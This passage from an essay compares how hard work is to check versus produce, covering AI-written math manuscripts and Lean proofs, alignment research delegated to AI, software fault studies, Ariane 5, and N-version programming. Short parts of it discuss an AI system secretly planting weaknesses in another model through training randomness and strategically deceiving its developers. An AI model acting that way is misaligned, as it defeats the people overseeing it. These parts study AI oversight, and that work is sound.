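These studies suggest that the faults remaining after a proof lie in its assumptions and specification, and that they are easier to look for because testers know which assumptions to check. The seL4 developers still run functional tests, partly to cover code that the proof assumes to be correct. A proof also cannot show that the specification describes the right behavior, and wrong requirements have caused many accidents.

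### Mathematical proofs with and without a machine check

Mathematicians have recently had to compare the two kinds of checking on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which fall into 372 groups. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

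Within 24 hours of their release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and two related papers depended on it. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* the company credits its own audit.

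A Lean check of the same argument would have caught the wrong sign. Seventeen corrections in 722 manuscripts is a rate of about 2%, but this is a poor guide to the number of errors in the unchecked manuscripts, because hardly anyone had time to read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In First Proof, an earlier experiment that set AI systems research problems, experts began to question several solutions that had looked credible at first, and Scientific American reported that vetting them all would take days.

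The unchecked results seem to be harder to check than they were to make. OpenAI says that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A human expert may need months to review a major result, and Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. This does not refute the claim that checking is easier, since it compares a fast maker with a slow checker, but it shows that the claim is useful only if the checker can keep up with the maker. When OpenAI used machines for both jobs, checking took less time. For its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, the company reported about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

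The Navier–Stokes result also shows that people still have things to check after Lean accepts a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thought that the Lean code did contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI said that its models might have come up with two proofs. So the Lean proof was probably correct, but it did not verify the paper's argument. In general, somebody also has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one that mathematicians care about. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because a theorem that takes a page to state may take a thousand pages to prove.

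On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of a theory in particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it, decided what to do with it. Until they and others are satisfied, outsiders have little reason to treat the problem as solved.

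### Whether research is easier to check than to do

In AI alignment, it matters a lot whether research, like these machine-checked proofs, is easier to check than to produce. In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* to build AI systems that do alignment research and have people evaluate the results. The plan depends on a principle he called "evaluation is easier than generation". He supported it with the complexity class NP, and by noting that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in and that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build.

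Leike's most quantitative example came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing one takes about 12 (four reviewers at three hours each). Yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, which he called an incredibly high rate for so little effort. The rate looks less impressive given that two committees each accepting a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). The committees clearly picked up something about the papers, but two committees can also agree because both missed the same flaw.

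Leike himself listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that some encrypted data contains one. When a piece of code is too risky to run because it may be malicious, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also warned that a malicious AI system could plant a weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and that a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

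Similar exceptions came up in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. One participant defended the common intuition that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that auditors catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. Another answered that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The first replied that on those terms nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result.

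They then turned to secure software. Both accepted that it is harder to confirm that arbitrary code is secure than to write secure code, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the checker has to look everywhere. The defender of checking proposed having someone, perhaps another AI, search for weaknesses and report them, since a reported weakness is usually easy to confirm. They had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once it was pointed out. A third participant objected that this process finds real faults to fix but never gives a reason to believe that none is left. This is the same gap as the one between a "yes" and a "no" in NP, and I think the objection holds. Reporting raises detectability, perhaps by a lot, but to learn that nothing remains one needs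 either a proof or a measurement of how often the search misses things.

Leike (2023) proposed such a measurement in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Researchers take an AI system's answer to a real question, insert a flaw, and show either the original or the flawed version to evaluators, some of whom have an AI assistant. Since the researchers know where the flaw is, they can count how often each group finds it and so directly estimate m for flaws of that kind. In an earlier experiment with text summaries, people who read criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might learn to spot any alteration, whether or not it was a flaw. The inserted flaws may also not resemble the ones a system would produce unprompted.

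Leike hoped to repeat the process in levels. People would supervise an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. He acknowledged that it is hard to know when a task has become too hard for the assistant to be trusted with it.

Wentworth thought that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, came from their different views on checking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guessed that Christiano believes solutions are generally easy to check, and that one can therefore delegate almost any work. People who know Christiano's views objected that he claims checking is *easier* than making, not that it is easy. A task that takes 10,000 hours to do and 5,000 to check is easier to check than to do, but checking it is still hard. One of them added that Christiano considers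 it hard to judge whether a job candidate is any good.

The correction matters for delegation because a checker who needs half as long as the maker can oversee one or two makers, but not a thousand. Wentworth went further in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He said he was not claiming that most important properties are hard to check. He needed only one such property, if people's survival depended on it, and his candidates included whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers. On this view, the average ease of checking is irrelevant, just as a low average m would not be reassuring if the one fault that kills patients had a high m.

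Leike argued against taking this pessimism too far. If evaluating alignment research were no easier than producing it, a human who solved the problem would be unable to convince anybody else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. He found this implausible. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason why the argument may not carry over to AI. People who evaluate a colleague's work usually know something about the colleague, for instance that she is trying to do good research and not just to get a good review. Evaluators may lack such evidence about how an AI produced its work, so they would have to rely more on the work itself, and the same paper could be harder to judge if an AI had written it.

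Carlsmith also separated kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Questions in the empirical sciences are vaguer, such as how to interpret a result, but researchers can run another experiment, and in mathematics and logic they can check a proof. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating these kinds of work. In *conceptual research*, people can only think and argue, because they have no experiments or proofs to settle disagreements. His examples are philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last a very long time, and he also includes part of alignment research, such as developing threat models and overall strategies. Leike had similarly conceded that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is progress.

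This division explains the evidence better than a general rule that checking is easier than making. Checking has the largest advantage for seL4, CompCert and the Lean proofs, which all belong to the formal group, where a machine can check a certificate. The NeurIPS committees had no such certificate, and their agreement was only moderately better than chance. The success of machine-checked proofs doesn't show that people could recognise a good strategy for aligning a powerful AI system by reading it.

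Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. He expects that researchers could first automate the empirical part of alignment research, where they can evaluate the results, and then use the automated researchers to test and improve methods for evaluating the conceptual part. For example, they might run many experiments on AI-assisted evaluation in fields where the right answers are known, and see whether the methods also work in philosophy or politics. It is uncertain whether they would, because it is hardest to say what a right answer is in those fields. Carlsmith also accepts that the case for trusting the automated researchers would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many experiments into one judgement about the risk.

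## The view that difficult work exposes its own faults

Testers spend most of their time where they expect trouble, and a part that everybody knows is difficult also tends to break as soon as somebody runs it. Some people conclude that builders make many mistakes in a hard part but testers find nearly all of them. The faults that escape would then be mostly in parts that everyone thought were easy, and the covariance of d and m would be negative.

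Suppose a program has two *modules*, or separately managed pieces of code. The builders leave 20 faults in one, a scheduler, and 5 in the other, a report printer. The testers might catch 80% of the faults in each module, or concentrate on the scheduler and catch 95% of its faults but only 40% of the printer's.

| Module | Faults made | Even testing: found / missed | Testing aimed at the scheduler: found / missed |
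|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 20 | 16 / 4 | 19 / 1 |
| Report printer | 5 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 3 |

The testers find far more faults in the scheduler whether testing is even or uneven. After release, the scheduler also causes most of the trouble if testing was even, but the printer does if it was uneven. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know where faults turned up both before and after release.

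### Two releases of a telephone switching system

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied faults found before and after release in two successive releases of the software for a telephone switching system. They randomly selected 140 new or changed modules from the first release and 246 from the second. Most had between 1,000 and 3,000 lines of code. The developers had traced 1,669 faults to the modules from the first release and 3,646 to those from the second. Fenton and Ohlsson counted faults from function and system tests as found before release, and faults from site tests and the first year of operation as found after it.

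They used these records to check several common beliefs among engineers, and confirmed that a few modules contain most of the faults. In the first release, the 20% of modules with the most faults found before release had 60% of those faults. All the faults found after release were in just 10% of the modules. These two groups made up only 30% and 12% of the code, which is evidence against the usual explanation that the worst modules are simply the biggest.

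Another belief was that the modules with the most faults before release would also have the most afterwards. Fenton and Ohlsson found no support for it. In the first release they studied, 93% of the faults found beforehand were in modules that had none afterwards, and in the second, 77% were. Even the link between the two stages of testing was weak. The modules that produced half of the faults in system testing had produced only 37% of those in function testing in the first release and 25% in the second.

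Measures of the code did not help much either. The number of lines was of limited use for predicting faults before release and of no use for predicting faults after it. *Cyclomatic complexity*, which is roughly the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one, did no better. There was weak evidence that the number of signals a module exchanged with other modules predicted faults, which is consistent with Perrow's emphasis on interactions.

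*Software Metrics Programs*, an article for managers that describes such data, gives the explanation this view depends on. A module may have a high fault count before release because people tested it well, and a low one afterwards because few customers use it.

The 93% is less dramatic than it sounds. All of the later faults in that release were in modules that made up 12% of the code, so the other modules would have held 88% of the early faults if those had been spread evenly over the code. The modules with later faults had a little over half as many early faults per line as the rest. This is the direction that the view predicts, but it rests on about 14 modules, and "no relation" would describe it almost as well as "an inverse relation". For this release, the result does rule out the possibility that the same modules were markedly worse for both early and later faults.

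### Two replications with the opposite result

Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the study on three successive telecommunications projects, two of them applications and one a platform for consumer products. They again found that a few modules had most of the faults. But modules with no faults after release had only 36%, 29% and 13% of the faults found before release, and modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards.

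Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, then studied five releases of Ericsson software for a mobile switching centre, with more than 18,000 faults. The comparable share was between 2% and 26%. The correlation between a module's faults before and after release was 0.27 in the first release and rose with each one, to 0.88 in the last. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The correlation between a module's faults in function testing and in system testing was between 0.82 and 0.96, although they warn that a few modules with very many faults disproportionately influence such figures.

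Galinac Grbac and colleagues also tabulated the share of the code in modules with later faults for each study. These shares make it possible to repeat the comparison with an even spread, except for the second release in the original study, for which the table gives no figure.

| Study and release | Share of code in modules with no later faults | Share of earlier faults in those modules |
|---|---|---|
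| Fenton and Ohlsson, first release | 88% | 93% |
| Andersson and Runeson, project 1 | 68% | 36% |
| Andersson and Runeson, project 2 | 59% | 29% |
| Andersson and Runeson, project 3 | 30% | 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 1 | 50% | 26% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 2 | 12% | 10% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 3 | 8% | 3% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 4 | 50% | 25% |
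| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, release 5 | 12% | 2% |

In all eight rows from the replications, modules with no later faults had fewer early faults than their share of the code would predict, typically about half as many. In Andersson and Runeson's first project, modules with later faults had nearly four times as many early faults per line as the others. The replications do disagree with Fenton and Ohlsson, but comparing 93% with 2% greatly exaggerates the disagreement, because the amount of code in modules without later faults varies so much.

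The amount of code in modules with no faults after release depends partly on how many such faults people found. In releases 1 and 4 of the third study, about 8% of all faults per line were found after release, and half the code was in modules that had none of these later faults. In the other three releases, the later faults were between 19% and 38% of the total, and hardly any code was in modules without them. Module size also matters, because a module of more than 10,000 lines, like most of Andersson and Runeson's, is less likely to have no faults than one of 2,000 lines.

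The three studies also defined faults after release differently. Fenton and Ohlsson included a year of operation, Andersson and Runeson only the first months, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues none. The later faults in the third study all came from site tests, in which engineers integrate the system into a network before it goes into service. Galinac Grbac and colleagues correctly point out that adding faults from operation could only lower the share of earlier faults found in modules without later faults, because a new fault can only remove a module from that group. But the correlations could still change, since customers might have found faults in quite different modules from the site testers. The third study therefore mostly shows that what one group of testers finds predicts what the next group will find.

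The systems also differed. The switching system in the original study came from more than 20 design centres, while a single site developed the products in the first replication, mostly in the programming language C. Andersson and Runeson suggested that some modules are more central to a system's architecture and therefore have more faults throughout its life.

### What a count of faults measures

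None of the three studies measured how much effort testers spent on each module. This is a serious gap, because the view is a claim about effort. Without that measurement, a count of faults is as ambiguous as the one for OS/360. If testers find 19 faults in a module, it may have had 20 or 95. The recorded count would be the same, but one fault would remain in the first case and 76 in the second.

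Adding the faults that customers report would not settle the matter, because customers never run into some of the remaining faults. Most faults cause failures extremely rarely, as Ed Adams found at IBM, and customers hardly use some modules.

*Software Metrics Programs* uses a sample of modules from a real system, whose developers had recorded faults carefully, to illustrate the problem. Modules Q and L had the most faults in total, but Q was very large, and A and L had the most faults per line. When the faults customers had met were counted separately, the worst modules were C and P. The article recommends recording the hours of testing for each module, so that managers can check whether anybody tested a module with no recorded faults.

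Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a study by Wu and others of a project in which the modules that had looked troublesome in testing, 61.6% of the total, produced only 5.6% of the faults found in the field. The next project, by the same experienced developers using the same languages and tools, did not show this pattern. Wu's team later attributed the difference to how much review and testing each project had received. That is close to what the view predicts, but the evidence is one project and an explanation found afterwards.

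IBM's data conflict with Fenton and Ohlsson's findings. *"Tail Splitting" to Predict Failing Software Modules* (Chillarege and Santhanam, 2006) cites an earlier IBM analysis of four releases of a large application, in which modules with more faults during development also had more in the field. Chillarege and Santhanam thought the difference might depend on whether testing had nearly exhausted the faults in the software, which they considered unlikely in a large product that is still growing.

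Their own study followed 1,565 modules of an operating system that had each shown at least one serious fault before release. They divided the testing into three phases and recorded the phases in which each module failed.

| Phases in which the module showed serious faults | Modules | Failed in customers' hands within six months |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 350 | 15% |
| Second only | 439 | 28% |
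| Third only | 391 | 8% |
| First and second | 220 | 50% |
| First and third | 82 | 10% |
| Second and third | 64 | 42% |
| All three | 19 | 63% |

The fourth row fits poorly with the idea that hard parts are safe once they have failed early and been repaired. These 220 modules had failed in two phases and then passed the third without a serious fault, yet half of them failed within six months of release. Chillarege and Santhanam had expected a clean final phase to be a good sign, though they noted that it could mean the final tests were inadequate. But the study did not record how heavily customers used each module, and heavy use would raise the figures in the last column whatever the quality of the code.

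### Testing effort in later research

*Defect prediction* research tries to forecast which code contains faults, usually so that testers can concentrate on it. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2020) notes that organisations commonly decide how much to test code by how critical and how faulty they believe it is. If so, the fault records researchers learn from already reflect earlier guesses about where the faults would be.

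Studies since 2020 have mostly assumed a value for effort instead of measuring it. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021) uses code size as a stand-in for effort but acknowledges that this may be wrong, since earlier work had found that complexity tracks the effort of correcting faults better than size does. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Test Strategies on Online Optimization* (2024) models the process more explicitly, with testers giving a module the full effort for its size if a forecast marks it as faulty and only a fraction of that effort if it is marked clean. In this model, the chance of overlooking a fault in a module marked clean is one minus that fraction, so testers who spend a quarter of the usual effort on such modules miss 75% of their faults.

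This model has the view built into it, because m is low wherever the forecast predicts faults. It also means that if testers barely test a module because a forecast marked it as clean, they will probably find no faults, and that result will lead the next forecast to mark it as clean again.

Predicting faults can still be useful. *Retrospective* (2025) reviews research into predicting faults from source code and describes models built for a telecommunications company. The models identified 87% of the faults and cut inspection effort by 72%, while faults after release fell by 44%. Testers seem to catch more faults when they know where to look, although this evidence comes from one company.

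*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison. It compares 7,128 faults that escaped testing in open-source C, C++ and Java projects with the same number that testing caught in the same projects. Every case is a known fault, so the comparison is about how easily faults are detected, not how many the builders made.

The escaped faults were concentrated in older code that developers changed often and heavily. In C and C++, they also took longer to fix and needed more complicated changes than the caught ones, while in Java the two groups took more similar effort to fix. Structural measures such as size and complexity distinguished the two groups less well than the code's history did, particularly in Java.

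The escaped faults do not seem to have been in obscure code that nobody worried about. If repeated change and long repairs are signs of difficulty, the harder faults were the ones that escaped, at least in C and C++. But the researchers did not measure testing effort either, and code that changes often may also be the code that people use most. They had to infer whether a fault had escaped from the report's wording, its labels and sometimes its author. A manual check of 400 reports found 12 mistakes, which suggests that the sorting was consistent, but it could not detect faults that customers never reported.

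### Ariane 5 flight 501

Fault counts don't show why people test one part and not another. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) gives those reasons in unusual detail. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, and about 40 seconds into the flight sequence it veered off course, broke up and exploded.

The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured its position in space and its movements. Their software was practically the same as on its predecessor, Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although alignment is meaningless once the rocket moves. On Ariane 4, this let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared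 for launch differently and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after main engine ignition. This is the same sort of mistake as Bloch's overflow and the Therac-25's counter, but here the conversion caused an error that shut the unit down. The backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned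 so sharply that the air tore it apart.

The engineers knew the danger of such conversions. They wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they analysed which variables could cause an error and found seven. They protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. For the horizontal value, this was true of Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check this reasoning, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

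The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but no specification required a test with the new flight path. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed the fault. The original plan was to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 the project decided to use a software imitation instead. It argued that the units had already been qualified on their own, the test signals would not be precise enough, only a model could simulate certain breakdowns, and the simulator ran too slowly for the units' timing. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

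The Ariane 501 accident supports the view more strongly than any other described so far. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, tests and reviews during the programme had led to thousands of corrections. The fault that destroyed the rocket was in a part that had already flown, and one suitable ground test would have revealed it. Nobody ran that test because nobody suspected that part. The inquiry board blamed a general attitude that software should be "considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", and recommended assuming the opposite.

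But the part was trusted even though it was not easy. The Board describes alignment as involving complex mathematical filters, and remarks that demanding requirements lead to software that is difficult to assess, which is closer to Hoare's position. Testers respond to the difficulty they expect, which may differ from the actual difficulty. The hard parts get the most testing if testers judge difficulty well, so m falls where d is high, but a hard part that they misjudge as easy gets little testing, and d and m are then both high. Testing where one expects trouble can therefore make the covariance negative in one project and positive in another.

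### Whether complexity scores measure difficulty

All this evidence relies on lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, which are easy to count but don't measure construction difficulty directly. A function that turns numbers into the names of the months may contain a dozen decisions, one for each month, which gives it a cyclomatic complexity of about 13. A binary search has about three decisions and scores about 4. But hardly anyone gets the months wrong, while most of the doctoral students in Bloch's story got the binary search wrong.

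The data fit this poorly too. Across the eight releases in the two replications, the correlation between a module's size and its total number of faults ranged from 0.05 to 0.62. Galinac Grbac and colleagues conclude that size explained at most 40% of the variation in faults in the three studies, and usually much less. Studies of Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, found somewhat steadier correlations of about 0.4 to 0.46, and one found that size was the most stable predictor of faults after release.

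Dividing faults by size does not solve the problem. Size is then both one of the quantities being compared and the denominator of the other, so faults per thousand lines can fall as modules grow even if size has no effect on how often builders make mistakes. In four of the five releases in the second replication, modules of more than 20,000 lines had the fewest faults per thousand lines, but this may not mean that big modules are easier to build.

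Complexity scores may be bad measures of difficulty, so their weak results are not good evidence that difficulty is unrelated to faults. Fault counts do reflect difficulty, but they also depend on the team's skill, the deadline, the amount of code and the thoroughness of the testers. Researchers can separate these influences only by having several teams write the same program from the same specification and running every version on the same inputs.

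## Do builders and testers make the same mistakes?

A tester who works out what a program's answer should be has to read the same specification as the programmer and cope with the same difficulties. If both make the same mistake, the test will pass even though the program is wrong. Much of the evidence on whether this happens comes from experiments that compare programmers with other programmers. Engineers ran these experiments because some hoped to make software more reliable by using several programs in place of one.

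In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all of them on every input and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some engineers also wanted to test such programs against each other, counting an answer as right whenever two programs agreed. Both methods assume that people who work separately make different mistakes.

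### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with one another. Another research group had already used the problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove the ambiguities that had caused trouble.

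The students tested their own programs using fifteen worked examples. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

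The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson took the failure rate p of each program and assumed independence. The probability that no program fails on a given input is then the product

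P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, is the sum of the chances that each particular program fails while the other 26 do not. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this is about 0.000126, or 126 inputs in a million. If the programs failed independently, the count would usually fall within one standard deviation, about 11, of that number. The observed count of 1,255 is 100 standard deviations above it, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

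Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but comparing cosines gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but checked for only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times in a million and another only 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

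Faults found in only one program were usually more ordinary, such as an `i` where the programmer meant `j`. That mistake caused 1,297 failures in a million inputs, so it had about a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests. The straight-line mistake, which caused 37 failures, had a 99% chance of going undetected.

So many of the faults may have been shared because some parts of the problem were harder than others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked in a questionnaire which parts had given them the most trouble. But Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may catch most of the slips that only one person makes and miss the misconceptions that many people have. A fault that many programmers make has a high d by definition, so this amounts to suggesting that the covariance of d and m is positive. The experiment could not settle this, because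 Knight and Leveson studied the programs only after the students had tested and corrected them.

### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They called its programming process casual and thought 200 acceptance tests far too few. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own experiment, testing before acceptance found 82 faults made by six teams, and only one pair was identical.

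Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had kept the acceptance test short on purpose, so that it would not remove the faults they wanted to study. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while those in an earlier experiment by Kelly failed on 27%, though they accepted that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and their critics had not reported whether failures coincided. When a NASA team that included Kelly collected data on coincident failures from 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

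The reply makes a convincing case that the programs did not fail independently, which is all Knight and Leveson had claimed. The criticism that a stricter process would leave fewer shared faults was still a conjecture, because nobody had yet tested it in a controlled comparison.

In the critics' experiment, two of the 82 faults that testing caught were identical, as were two of the eleven that it missed and people found after acceptance. Knight and Leveson took the higher share among the missed faults as a sign that testing leaves shared faults behind, although two pairs are very little evidence. They also cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They argued that this was because people who write test data are likely to make the same errors as people who write programs.

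Voting still helped. Groups of three programs, chosen from the 27 and voting together, failed on average on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one in a million.

### Why separate work is not enough

A year before the experiment was published in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programs written separately should not be expected to fail independently. Their argument uses the difficulty function, θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x.

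Two teams work separately, so on any particular input their programs do fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs the system receives, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so this can be written as

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

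Independence predicts only the first term, E[θ]². The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, a hundred times as many. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

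This is the escaped-fault formula with a second builder in the tester's place. If testers and builders find exactly the same things difficult, m rises and falls with d, the covariance becomes a variance, and coupling is unavoidable unless everything is equally difficult.

The strength of the effect depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.4 under independence. In 2004, researchers estimated the difficulty function from over six thousand programs written for another, fairly simple problem. Groups of these programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. Yet the difficulty function was fairly flat, so using more than one program would have improved reliability by nearly as much as independence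 predicts. If complexity hides faults, we would expect difficulty to vary more in harder problems. Coupling should then be worst where construction is hardest, but two problems are too few to establish that.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different languages or tools. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty functions for the two methods, then

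P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

and the covariance can be negative. In the example above, if the second team found a different 1% of inputs hard, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than independence.

Keeping teams apart, however, can make some errors harder to catch. Airbus has used differently written programs in several of its aircraft, but *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against them for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. A company that separates its testers from its builders so that they will not share assumptions faces a similar choice between independence and communication.

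### Two ways of looking for the same fault

The theory applies to testers more directly if faults take the place of inputs. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) let θ_A(i) be the probability that one use of method A misses fault i. This is m for a given method and kind of fault. The chance that two methods both miss a randomly chosen fault is the product of their average miss probabilities plus the covariance between those probabilities. Using one method twice makes the covariance a variance. Unless the method finds all faults equally easily, the second round therefore always does worse than it would if the two rounds missed faults independently, because a fault that escaped the first round is probably one that the method is bad at finding.

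They illustrated the model with data that psychologists had collected on railway signalling software. The psychologists trained university students either to check code by reading it or to test a program by running it. They put eight faults in each of two programs, all taken from their fieldwork at signalling companies. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained, and each looked for the faults in both programs.

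The average checker missed 43% of the faults and the average tester 48%, but they often missed different ones. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers. From these results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would escape two rounds of work.

| Two rounds of work | Share of faults that both rounds miss |
|---|---|
| Checking twice | 24.4% |
| Testing twice | 30.6% |
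| Checking once and testing once | 18.9% |
| Checking once and testing once, if the two were independent | 20.6% |

Combining the methods was better than repeating the more effective one, and slightly better than it would have been if they missed faults independently. The advantage over independence came mostly from one of the two programs, where the covariance was −0.038. In the other it was +0.004, so the methods had a slight tendency to miss the same faults, but combining them was still better than using either twice. Littlewood and colleagues also proved that when two rounds of either method would be equally good, one round of each is better.

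Labelling faults give more direct evidence on whether builders and testers make the same mistakes. Signalling engineers have to translate the permitted movements of trains into labels that a computer can read. The fieldwork showed that they made mistakes both when writing these labels and when independently checking a colleague's.

| Kind of fault in the experiment | Missed by checkers | Missed by testers |
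|---|---|---|
| Involving route labels (4 faults) | 70% | 29% |
| Other (12 faults) | 33% | 55% |

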